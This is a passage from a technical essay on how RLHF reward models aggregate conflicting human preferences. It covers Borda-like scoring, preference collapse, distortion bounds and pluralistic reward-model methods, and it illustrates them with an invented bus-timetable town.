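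### Strong preferences held by a minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical company that builds an AI assistant to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less. Most students get slightly better answers, while low-income students lose information they need to tell whether they can afford college.

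As an invented example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes and reading about the grant lowers their utility by 1 unit each, while it raises each low-income user's utility by 20. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the fitted score for mentioning it is about 1.4 points lower than for omitting it. The comparisons and scores would be the same if low-income users gained 200 units each.

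A sample with more low-income students would help only if they became a majority, or if the company weighted their answers more heavily. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how a Borda count loses the strength of people's preferences. It replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in her own ranking, then averages the percentiles. A night worker values timetable C at 10, but it would count the same if she valued it at 4.1, because it would still be her first choice. When a person's utilities follow a bell curve, converting them to percentiles squeezes both ends of the scale, so very strong likes and dislikes lose the most weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this could sometimes be good, since a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

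They also ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone's utility for an option below 0.8 equals its number. For an option numbered a, where a is at least 0.8, half the population has utility 2a and the other half has 0, so the average is still a. A function that tracked average utility would keep rising past 0.8. The Borda score, calculated with the percentile formula, instead falls from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it. The utilities that standard training learned closely matched the Borda scores. The learned function gave the options above 0.8 lower utilities because people disagreed about them, even though they were the best on average.

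Aouad and colleagues find a related effect, in which the people with the firmest preferences have the least influence on the learned function. They assume that utilities are linear in an answer's features and that the differences between the compared answers follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, standard training learns a weighted average of the users' utility functions. A user's weight is the average of q(1 − q) over her comparisons, where q is her chance of picking the first answer. Someone who always splits 50–50 gets a weight of 0.25, and someone who always splits 99–1 gets about 0.01.

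Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training still ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. The proof excludes some unusual distributions. Random slips by tired annotators might meet these conditions, but the residents' utilities for the timetables don't, because they range only from 4 to 6 for B and from 3 to 10 for C.

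The same paper reports a test of a real conflict in data from Anthropic, where annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness did so for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%. Pooling the data had some benefit, since the combined model judged ordinary helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy, against 49.5% for the harmlessness model. But annotators applying the harmlessness standard would presumably have rejected most of the harmful answers that the combined model ranked above safe ones.

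### How a small lead in the scores becomes preference collapse

So far the minority has only lost ground in a ranking. The last step of RLHF turns the ranking into a policy, and here the minority can lose almost everything. Besides rewarding the language model for high scores, developers penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training reaches the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to

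(its probability under the starting policy) × exp(k × its score)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting policy towards better-scoring outputs, and notes that with a weak enough penalty the policy concentrates on the top scorers.

With a starting policy that gives each timetable the same chance, the fitted scores of 1.17, 1.03 and 0 lead to these probabilities:

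| k | A: more peak buses | B: balanced | C: night buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| 3 | 60% | 39% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 81% | 19% | 0.0007% |

A quarter of the town ranks C first. At k = 1 the night buses run in 14% of months, and at k = 10 they run in about one month in 150,000. The residents and their answers are the same in every row. The developers have only multiplied the scores by a larger number, which they might do to make the system more decisive.

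Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and traced it to the KL penalty. If there are two answers and 60% of people prefer the first, the fitted scores differ by ln(60/40), and a policy that starts at 50–50 with k = 1 ends at exactly 60–40. That match depends on both the even start and the value of k. With k = 10, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, so the policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. If the starting model already gave the first answer 90% of the time, then even with k = 1 the odds would be 9 × 1.5 to 1, or 93%, because the penalty keeps the new policy close to the starting model, which may be unrelated to what the public wants.

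Collapse is also a separate issue from the voting rule. Even at k = 1, the policy gives B a 40% chance, although only 20% of residents like it best, because Borda scores reward second places. If k were large, a policy based on a perfect measure of average utility would collapse too, but onto C in this town.

These percentages assume that training reaches its optimum and can set the probability of every answer freely. Real training stops earlier and adjusts one large network for all prompts at once, so the formula doesn't show how much variety a particular chatbot has lost. Measuring that loss would require sampling many answers to the same contested question and comparing the share that takes each position with the share of the people the chatbot serves who hold it.

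### Near-duplicate options

A Borda score also depends on which other options are on the list, so adding near-copies of one option can change the winner. B leads A by 0.60 to 0.55 in the version of the town where the daytime users rank the timetables B, C, A. Suppose the planning software generates three more versions of A, each with a few departures moved by a minute. Residents don't care about the difference and choose between versions of A at random. Each version of A then wins half of its comparisons with the other three and 55% of those with B and with C, so its Borda score is 0.52. B is compared with four versions of A, which each beat it, and only one C, so its score drops to 0.51 and it falls behind A.

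The problem is especially awkward for language models because developers usually sample candidate answers from a model. Halpern and colleagues point out that one substantive answer can appear many times in different wording, order or length, and that the number of variants depends more on the sampling than on what people want. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

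Ariel Procaccia and colleagues propose a repair that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Four paraphrases would then share roughly the weight of a single answer. They prove that, if preferences change smoothly between similar answers, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores of the others. But someone still has to define the distance between answers. A measure that puts "run more night buses" next to "run more buses" would treat two different policies as one.

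### How a restricted function can reverse a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one option to another, Borda-like scores will rank the preferred option higher, as long as each score can be set freely. Real reward models can't set each score freely, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. They compute every score from features of the answer with one shared set of parameters, so a change that makes one comparison more accurate can make another less accurate.

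An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A system scores four timetables as a × (extra peak buses) + b × (comfort), where training sets a and b. Every resident values comfort, but 60% want more peak buses and 40% want fewer. Both groups care twice as much about one bus as about one unit of comfort.

| Timetable | Extra peak buses | Comfort | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
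| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 5 | 0 | 0.49 |
| M | 1 | −1 | 0.23 |

All the residents prefer J to K, because J is slightly more comfortable and otherwise identical. In each of the other five pairs, the timetable with more peak buses wins by 60 to 40. In the best fit, a is about 0.10 and b is about −0.13, so the system counts comfort against a timetable and ranks K above J.

This happens because L and M both beat K by 60 to 40, although L has five extra buses and M has only one. To match L's result, each extra bus can be worth only about 0.1 points, which gives M too small a lead over K. M's only other difference from K is that it is less comfortable, so a negative value for comfort closes the gap. That value gets the unanimous pair wrong, but J and K are so similar that the error barely worsens the overall fit. Every resident's own preferences fit the same kind of formula with a positive value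 for comfort, so the formula could have matched the unanimous preference.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with a wide class of training objectives, including the standard one, when scores are a linear function of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer kinds of function. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Developers often train the features along with the final scores, which gives the model more freedom, and perfect unanimity is rare among real annotators. But every standard voting rule passes this test, so developers can't defend a trained reward model just by saying it approximates a Borda count.

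### How much average utility gets lost

Many developers would accept a rule they hadn't chosen if its results were good on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that average reward is the best target for a single policy that serves people who disagree, but that reaching it requires information about the annotators.

Anonymous comparisons are not enough to identify the timetable with the highest average value. Suppose a second town has the same commuters and daytime users as the first, but each night worker values A at 3.9, B at 4 and C at 4.1. Everyone ranks the timetables as in the first town, so the two towns give identical data. Yet C has the highest average in the first town, 5.30, while in the second A has the highest, about 5.28, and C has the lowest, about 3.83. No method can distinguish the towns using error-free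 comparisons, however many it collects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result in general.

People's errors carry some information about how strong their preferences are. A commuter who barely prefers A to B will sometimes pick B by mistake, while a night worker who strongly prefers C to A will almost never pick A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this to measure how much a method can lose. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows her own Bradley–Terry model, so she picks x over y with probability s(β × (her utility for x − her utility for y)). A larger β means more consistent answers. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could reach divided by the average utility the method reaches, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that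 some population would get only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

With the town's utilities divided by 10 to fit this scale, the Borda scores become:

| Residents' answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, very inconsistent | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| β = 10, fairly consistent | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| No errors | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

When residents are very inconsistent, the scores rank the timetables by their averages, and C wins. In this range the formula for s is nearly a straight line, so a preference that is ten times as strong shifts the probability almost ten times as far from 50%. As answers become more consistent, the curve flattens. A night worker who is already certain to choose C can't become more certain, however much is at stake, so the number of commuters increasingly determines the ranking.

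Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.0 for β = 10. Their proof uses a population in which a small minority cares only about one option and everyone else has a very slight preference for all the others. For β = 10, about 9% of people could have utility 1 for option a and 0 for the rest, while the other 91% have 0 for a and 0.02 for everything else. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the data look like coin flips and nobody can tell which option is a, although its average utility is about five times that of any other.

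They compare RLHF with this limit and with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in pairwise comparisons. Nash learning reaches the limit exactly, whatever the starting policy and the KL penalty. Without a penalty, RLHF picks the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most the square of the limit (25 for β = 10). When β is large, the Borda winner's distortion is at least roughly β in the worst case.

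With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. In one example, nearly everyone thinks answer c is excellent, a is slightly useful and b is worthless, while a tiny minority likes only b. Almost all the annotators' comparisons include c, which usually wins. For β = 10, suppose that a is worth 0.1 to the majority, that the minority is 3 people in 10,000, and that c appears 10,000 times as often as a or b. The minority's votes then make b lose to c very slightly less often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. Suppose also that the starting model almost never produces c and the penalty keeps it that way. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, whose average utility is about 1/330 of a's. Direct comparisons between a and b would have exposed the mistake, but the data contain hardly any.

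Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026) that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch in such examples, not from RLHF itself. They analyse a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. In a representative range of penalty strengths, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces it. Because of the logarithm, a ten-thousandfold mismatch contributes a factor of only about 9. When the comparisons match the starting model's outputs, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee.

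The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues said their example depends on a mismatch, and they left the matched case open. The papers differ mainly in which case they treat as normal and in the clipping. A developer who has annotators compare fresh outputs from the model she is about to train is close to the matched case. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers may not be, and one who keeps training on old comparisons after her model has changed is not. For developers of the first kind, the reply seems to me to remove the most alarming result against RLHF.

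Even in the matched case, RLHF isn't necessarily close to perfect. According to the abstract of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF comes within a constant factor of a limit that grows with β. When people answer consistently, that limit can be several times worse than the best possible model. The paper's lay summary makes a stronger claim, that RLHF in the matched case can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model.

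These are also worst cases, and ordinary populations may do much better. If the town's system picks A, average utility is 4.30 out of a possible 5.30, a ratio of 1.23. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used real people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results on held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.28. A method that could serve different groups different coffees lowered it to 1.08. Coffee is not a contested public question, and a town can't give each group its own timetable, but the loss was far smaller than the theoretical limits allow.

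Distortion measures the loss in average utility, so some people can fare very badly even when the ratio is low. The town's ratio of 1.23, for example, comes from a timetable that gives every night worker a utility of 0. Neither side of this dispute therefore offers any assurance to a council that cares about the worst-off group.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that keeps a single function and changes only how developers fit it. Standard training aims to match the percentage on each pair, so a 95–5 split requires a wider gap in scores than a 55–45 split. Their sign estimator only maximizes the number of recorded comparisons in which the chosen answer scores higher. If the function is flexible enough and majority preferences don't form a cycle, it ranks each pair the way the majority does.

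The majority's choice between two options shows which has the higher average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people who value an option more than average are balanced by equally many who value it less by the same amount. Two options with the same average utility then split comparisons 50–50, and an option with a higher average always wins more than half. The size of the majority also depends on how people's preferences vary, which misleads standard training.

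The sign estimator was tested on 200 "digital twins", language-model simulations of real people based on about 500 survey answers each. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to another across 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 training comparisons, a function from standard training ranked the answers differently from the twins' true average utility on about 13% of the pairs, compared with just under 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that uses annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. It assumes that preferences are symmetric, and the twins' were not, so it tolerates some departure from that assumption. But the twins are simulations, and two of them typically differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer an answer, which is mild compared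 with a dispute over night buses.

When a few people have much more at stake than everyone else, symmetry fails badly. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% prefer option 1 to a reference option by 1 unit and 30% strongly prefer the reference. If the 30% prefer it by 10 units, option 1 lowers average utility by 2.3 but still wins about 51% of the comparisons. With only one pair, standard training and the sign estimator both follow the majority, so both wrongly rank option 1 above the reference. Preferences over the timetables are lopsided in the same way. For C, 75 residents are 1.3 or 2.3 points below the average and 25 are 4.7 points above it. With error-free answers, the sign estimator ranks A first and C last, as standard training does.

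## Learning the distribution of preferences from people's judgments

Learning how preferences vary takes more data than fitting one function, so developers first need to know whether people's answers vary because they want different things. If residents mostly agree and sometimes click the wrong button, averaging their answers is right, and a preference distribution would only preserve the mistakes.

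### Telling carelessness from disagreement

Staff can tell apart the two towns described earlier, one split 60–40 between firm supporters and opponents and the other split 60–40 because everybody wavers, by asking the same residents twice. In both towns, two different residents give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). When staff repeat the question, nobody in the first town changes her answer, while residents of the second contradict themselves 48% of the time, as often as they contradict each other.

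Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a measurement. They score an answer for one option as +1 and an answer for the other as −1, and consider each person's long-run average answer. Lasting disagreement, written τ, is the variance of those averages across people. They prove that

(disagreement rate between people) − (disagreement rate within a person) = τ / 2

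so τ is 0.96 in the first town and 0 in the second. Without repeated questions, a 60–40 split is compatible with every value in between.

Some residents may also have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. In a 60–40 split, up to 80% of residents could be picking at random, with the other 20% all on the winning side. A "no preference" button lets a bus planner count them. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking further questions when many people have no preference, personalising when lasting disagreement is high, and otherwise treating the variation as noise. In their simulations, a developer needed both the repeats and the button to choose reliably among these responses, although they built the simulations directly from their own theory. The planner can't personalise a timetable, so for her a high τ is a reason to keep the distribution.

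The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her underlying preference. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her disagreement with others will look more lasting than it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test that tried to limit this by waiting three days and hiding people's earlier choices. Ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where coin flips would have given 50%. They therefore contradicted themselves 32% of the time, so if different people disagreed on, say, 40% of such pairs, only 8 of those 40 percentage points would reflect lasting disagreement. The sample is tiny, but "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" judgment.

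*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each annotator's judgments varied within a theme with how much they would have varied at random. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their inconsistency varied continuously instead of separating them into a reliable group and an unreliable one. Any cut-off for excluding careless annotators is therefore a judgment call.

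The question itself can also cause disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of disagreement in annotated datasets into ten categories and traces most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks and the style of the answers. Two residents asked to pick "the better timetable for the hospital stop" may disagree because one is thinking of patients and the other of nurses. Neither is careless, and they may want the same things. Rewriting the question would help more than asking more people.

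### Keeping vote shares instead of majority labels

To learn how common a preference is, developers need several people to judge the same pair, and they need to keep every vote. If they keep only the majority's answer, the town's data look as if every resident ranked the timetables A, B, C. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers trained several prominent systems only on majority answers.

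Another advantage of vote shares is that the share preferring A to B stays the same however often staff ask about other timetables, while scores fitted to pooled comparisons can change. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the Borda ranking of the options under different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

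With few judges, the shares are noisy. Four judges drawn from an evenly divided public will be unanimous one time in eight. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise matters less for training than one might expect. If a share p of the public prefers one answer and n judges vote, sampling adds p(1 − p)/n on average to the squared error of any model. The best model therefore still has the lowest error on average, but its measured error is higher than its true error. With four judges and an even split, a perfect model would have an average measured squared error of 0.0625.

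### A spread of scores for each option

The smallest change to an ordinary reward model is to give each option a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In their mean-and-variance version, the network outputs two numbers for an option a, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which describe a bell curve of utilities across hidden contexts. The predicted chance that a beats b is the chance that a random draw from a's curve exceeds one from b's:

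Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

Φ(z) is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. When an annotator prefers a, the loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of that preference, and training adjusts the means and spreads to reduce the total loss.

Suppose a's mean is one point higher than b's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted chance that an annotator picks a is 92%, and the loss is 0.08 if she does and 2.54 if she picks b. If both are 2, the chance falls to 64% and the losses become 0.45 and 1.02. The loss is therefore lower with narrow curves when annotators agree and with wide curves when they conflict. A standard model could also reach 64% by moving the two scores closer together, but that would change its predictions for other comparisons involving a or b. In the simulation described earlier, where the population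 split over options numbered 0.8 and above, the method correctly gave those options wide curves. A second version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utilities, so it can represent an option that people either love or hate.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = (variance of the options' means) / (variance of the options' means + average variance within an option)

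If r² is 1, the option alone determines its utility. If r² is near 0, utility depends almost entirely on who is judging or on some other hidden context. In the town, the timetables' average true utilities have a variance of 0.17, while residents' true utilities for a single timetable have an average variance of 4.76, so r² is about 0.03.

They tested the measure on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Anthropic described earlier:

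| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness judgments | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected more hidden context in the combined data, although neither received labels showing which standard an annotator had used. The mean-and-variance model did this without losing accuracy. After training on the combined data, it scored 68.4% on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2% for a standard model. Developers can also use the spreads to avoid contested answers.

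However, the same helpfulness data give an r² of 0.89 under one model and 0.63 under the other, so r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets under the same model. Carelessness also lowers r², just as hidden context does, so a low value doesn't show that people disagree. Developers still need repeated questions to find out whether they do.

The formula also draws the two utilities independently, as if one resident scored A and a different resident scored C. With the town's true utilities, A would beat C in 56% of independent draws, but 75% of residents prefer A. To match the comparisons, the model has to learn spreads that differ from the real ones. With only three timetables, the data don't determine which spreads it learns. One set of bell curves that fits all three percentages exactly gives C by far the widest spread, and another gives C no spread at all.

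Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate spread for each option doesn't record who gave which scores. Suppose the town alternates between A and C each month. Separate spreads show that some residents score A at 0 and some score C at 3, but not whether they are the same people. If they were, those residents would average 1.5. In fact the night workers, who score A at 0, score C at 10, and no group averages less than 4. The missing information matters when people live with a series of outcomes, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that for a one-off choice, such as a single chatbot answer, the spread for that answer is enough.

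### Groups of people and positions in a shared space

Models that learn a whole utility function for each kind of person keep those connections. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013), a paper from around 2000 that later reappeared online, treats a person's utility for an outcome as an uncertain quantity. Everyone belongs to one of a few types, and within each type, utilities follow a bell curve in many dimensions, which includes correlations between the utilities of different outcomes. Because nobody records who belongs to which type, an algorithm estimates how likely each person is to belong to each one, uses those estimates to update the description of the types, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

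Chajewska and Koller applied the method to interviews with 51 women about prenatal testing. The interviews covered 22 outcomes, such as an early test followed by a miscarriage, and measured utilities both through gambles and on a visual scale. These two measures give very different numbers, so the researchers analysed the results separately. In both cases a model with three types scored best, although they warned that the database was too small to reveal the true structure. One practical aim was to shorten such interviews, which covered only about ten outcomes an hour. Once a clinic has a good model of the population, it can narrow down a new patient's utilities with a few well-chosen questions and check unusual sets of answers for mistakes.

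*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) adds more structure by assuming that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Commuters and night workers might agree that A has the shortest waits at peak hours and C the best night service, but weigh those two things differently. The method learns one shared score for each value and a set of weights for each group. More groups can match people's comparisons more closely, but some groups may be nearly identical, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure both how well the groups fit their members and how much the two most similar groups differ. Such groups are easy to explain to a council. But developers need to know who made each judgment, and in this method each person must also judge the options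 on every value separately.

Assigning each person to one group also misdescribes a resident who works late twice a week, since she is partly a commuter and partly a night worker. Latent-variable models can instead give each person a position in a shared space, which an algorithm infers from her answers. In an ideal-point model, the options have positions too, and people prefer whichever option is nearer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that their method needs more data from each new person than methods that use such positions. But methods that use positions can require strong assumptions about the space, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

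Other models let only the strength of preferences vary. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO multiplies every difference in score by the same number, β, before converting it into a probability. MixDPO learns a distribution of β and averages the resulting probabilities. It improved overall performance by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and the gains were largest where preferences seemed to vary most. But β is always positive, so every value favours the same answer. The model can represent someone who barely prefers A to C, but not the night workers, who prefer C.

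### A small weighted set of reward models

A developer can also keep several complete reward models, each with its own ranking of the options. This preserves connections between options that a separate spread for each option would lose, and no one has to define groups beforehand.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues build such a set by repeated filtering. They start with many random reward functions and put the recorded comparisons in random order. The algorithm goes through the comparisons one at a time, removing every function that gets the current one wrong. It skips any comparison that no remaining function gets right. Each new random order gives priority to different comparisons, so it tends to select a different function. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the selected functions and repeats the process. The theory behind it assumes that answers contain no errors, and it covers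 which viewpoints belong in the set rather than how common each one is.

Halpern and colleagues call a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer matches the share of people who prefer it. If 25% of people prefer C to A, the models that score C higher should together hold 25% of the weight. To measure how close a set comes to this, they square the difference between the two shares and average the result over prompts and pairs of answers sampled from a base model. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if this average is at most ε.

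In the town, a small set of reward models can predict people's judgments well. A single model that ranks A, B, C predicts that everyone sides with the majority on each pair, so its mean squared error is (0.45² + 0.25² + 0.25²) / 3, or 0.109. Adding a second model that ranks C, B, A, with a weight of 0.25, changes the predicted share to 75% for every pair. This is correct for two pairs and 20 points too high for A against B, so the error falls to 0.013.

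A set with one reward model for every annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but developers don't know those models and couldn't run so many. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect set is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This is true even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares, although a perfect set of moderate size always exists in that case. The difficulty comes from deciding which tables of vote shares a population could produce. For example, no population can have 70% preferring A to B, 70% preferring B to C and 70% preferring C to A. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%. This is easy to check for three options, but the number of such constraints becomes enormous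 when there are many.

Halpern and colleagues prove that approximate calibration requires only a number of models proportional to 1/ε, however many people or answers there are. In a simplified version of the argument, we draw k people at random and give each one's reward model equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers one answer, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 models must therefore have a squared error of 0.01 or less. Developers can't construct that set this way, because nobody has the individual reward functions to draw from. Halpern and colleagues also show that developers can remove outlier models without losing much calibration.

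To find a set in practice, they add one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later model on the errors that remain, adjusting all the weights after each addition. For the timetables, an idealised version that tries every ranking at each step picks A, B, C first and C, B, A second. The best weight for the second ranking is about 0.32 rather than 0.25, which lowers the error to 0.009. The third ranking is B, A, C, and the weights then become 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, which match the town exactly. The procedure does not guarantee an exact match when the reward models are neural networks.

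They tested the method on four datasets, using versions of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta:

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Source of the votes | Average votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Scores from models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

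On prompts held out from training, sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains levelled off around six models. The models also ranked new answers differently from one another. They differed least on Reddit TL;DR, a small dataset of summaries on which judges mostly agreed. PersonalLLM provides little evidence about people's preferences because its votes come from models.

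The comparison with a single model treats the model's higher-scoring answer as everyone's choice, so it shows less than it seems to. Read as probabilities, the Bradley–Terry scores fitted earlier predict the town's vote shares with an error of about 0.0002, much better than two rankings do. But they don't provide a separate viewpoint to train on. Training a policy hard on those scores pushes it towards A, whereas training on the second ranking can produce a policy that runs night buses. Halpern and colleagues judge each model by the order of its scores partly because that order largely determines what a trained policy does. So the experiments show that a few reward models can reproduce the votes on pairs, but not that any of the models matches the views of real people.

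### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Even perfect calibration does not determine the town's first choices. In the true population, 55% rank the timetables A > B > C, 20% rank them B > A > C, and 25% rank them C > B > A. Suppose instead that 30% rank them A > B > C, 45% rank them B > A > C, and 25% rank them C > A > B. In both cases, 55% prefer A to B, 75% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C, so no amount of anonymous data on pairs can distinguish the two populations. But A is the first choice of 55% in the true population and 30% in the other, B's share is 20% in the true population and 45% in the other, and C's is 25% in both.

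Night buses may not be anyone's first choice. The same percentages would result if 30% ranked the timetables A, B, C, 25% A, C, B, 20% B, A, C, and 25% B, C, A. The data are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 25% of people having C as their favourite. A system that uses the learned distribution to estimate how many people most want each timetable could therefore be badly wrong while matching every recorded vote share.

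Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim only to find some set of models that matches the pairs, and they say that learning people's favourites from a longer list would require richer questions, such as ones that ask people to rank several answers or pick the best one.

Structural assumptions can narrow the possibilities, but the result then depends on which assumption is made. Suppose every resident and every timetable has a position on a line, and people prefer timetables closer to their own position. If B lies between A and C, nobody can rank B last, and the only population that fits the data is the true one. If A lies between B and C, nobody can rank A last, and the only population that fits has the 30–45–25 split. The comparisons fit both orders perfectly. Someone who knows that B is a compromise between peak and night service has a good reason to put it in the middle,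 but that knowledge comes from the timetables, not the votes.

Anonymous comparisons also leave the average utilities undetermined, as the example of the two towns in the previous section showed. Shirali and colleagues prove that this holds under a wide range of assumptions about how people make errors. They also show why comparisons are a poor basis for maximin. Adding ten points to all of a night worker's scores would change none of her answers but could make somebody else the worst off. They prove, under mild conditions, that a rule for combining people's scores must be a weighted sum plus a constant if it has to give the same combined ranking for all the scores that fit their comparisons.

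### What more answers from the same person can recover

Linking answers from the same person can solve the first-choice problem. If staff ask each resident to compare A with B and then B with C, 55% in the true town pick A and then B, while only 30% do so in the alternative. With three timetables and error-free answers, two comparisons per resident are enough to recover the share of every ranking, as long as different residents get different pairs of questions. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must rank them A, B, C, and the same reasoning identifies the other five rankings. Staff need to record which answers came from the same person, but they don't need names.

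Recovering the strength of preferences is harder. Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct DPO, which treats the public as one person with average scores. If d is the average difference between people's scores for two answers, and V is the variance of that difference across people, the share preferring the higher-scoring answer is approximately

s(d) + ½ × s″(d) × V

where s″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve s. Standard DPO leaves out the second term. To estimate V, they train a model to predict how often the same person would make both of two choices. This shows how much people's chances of choosing an answer vary, which is τ divided by four, and a further step converts that variation into a variance of scores. In a simulation with three equally common types of user, standard DPO favoured a compromise that was not the best on average, and the corrected version favoured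 the answers that were.

With only two options, the correction changes the size of the majority's lead but not which answer leads, unless V is greater than 4, because the second term is zero when d is zero. More generally, you can't always tell which side cares more from two answers per person to the same question. Suppose the residents of a town split evenly between X and Y overall, and a second town is identical except that each resident's chances of picking X and Y are swapped, so someone who would have picked X 90% of the time picks it 10% of the time. With two answers per resident, both towns have the same proportions of X twice, Y twice and one of each. But if X has the higher average utility in the first town, Y has it in the second. A third answer from each resident can distinguish the two towns.

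Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are enough. They assume that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same known β. If a person picks X in W out of d tries, one of their methods estimates her utility difference as

(H(W) − H(d − W)) / β

where H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) is 0. It then averages these estimates over people. In an example from the previous section, 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% oppose it by 10, so it lowers average utility by 2.3 but still wins 51% of comparisons. With β = 1, the method's average estimates are:

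| Answers per person | Average estimate |
|---|---|
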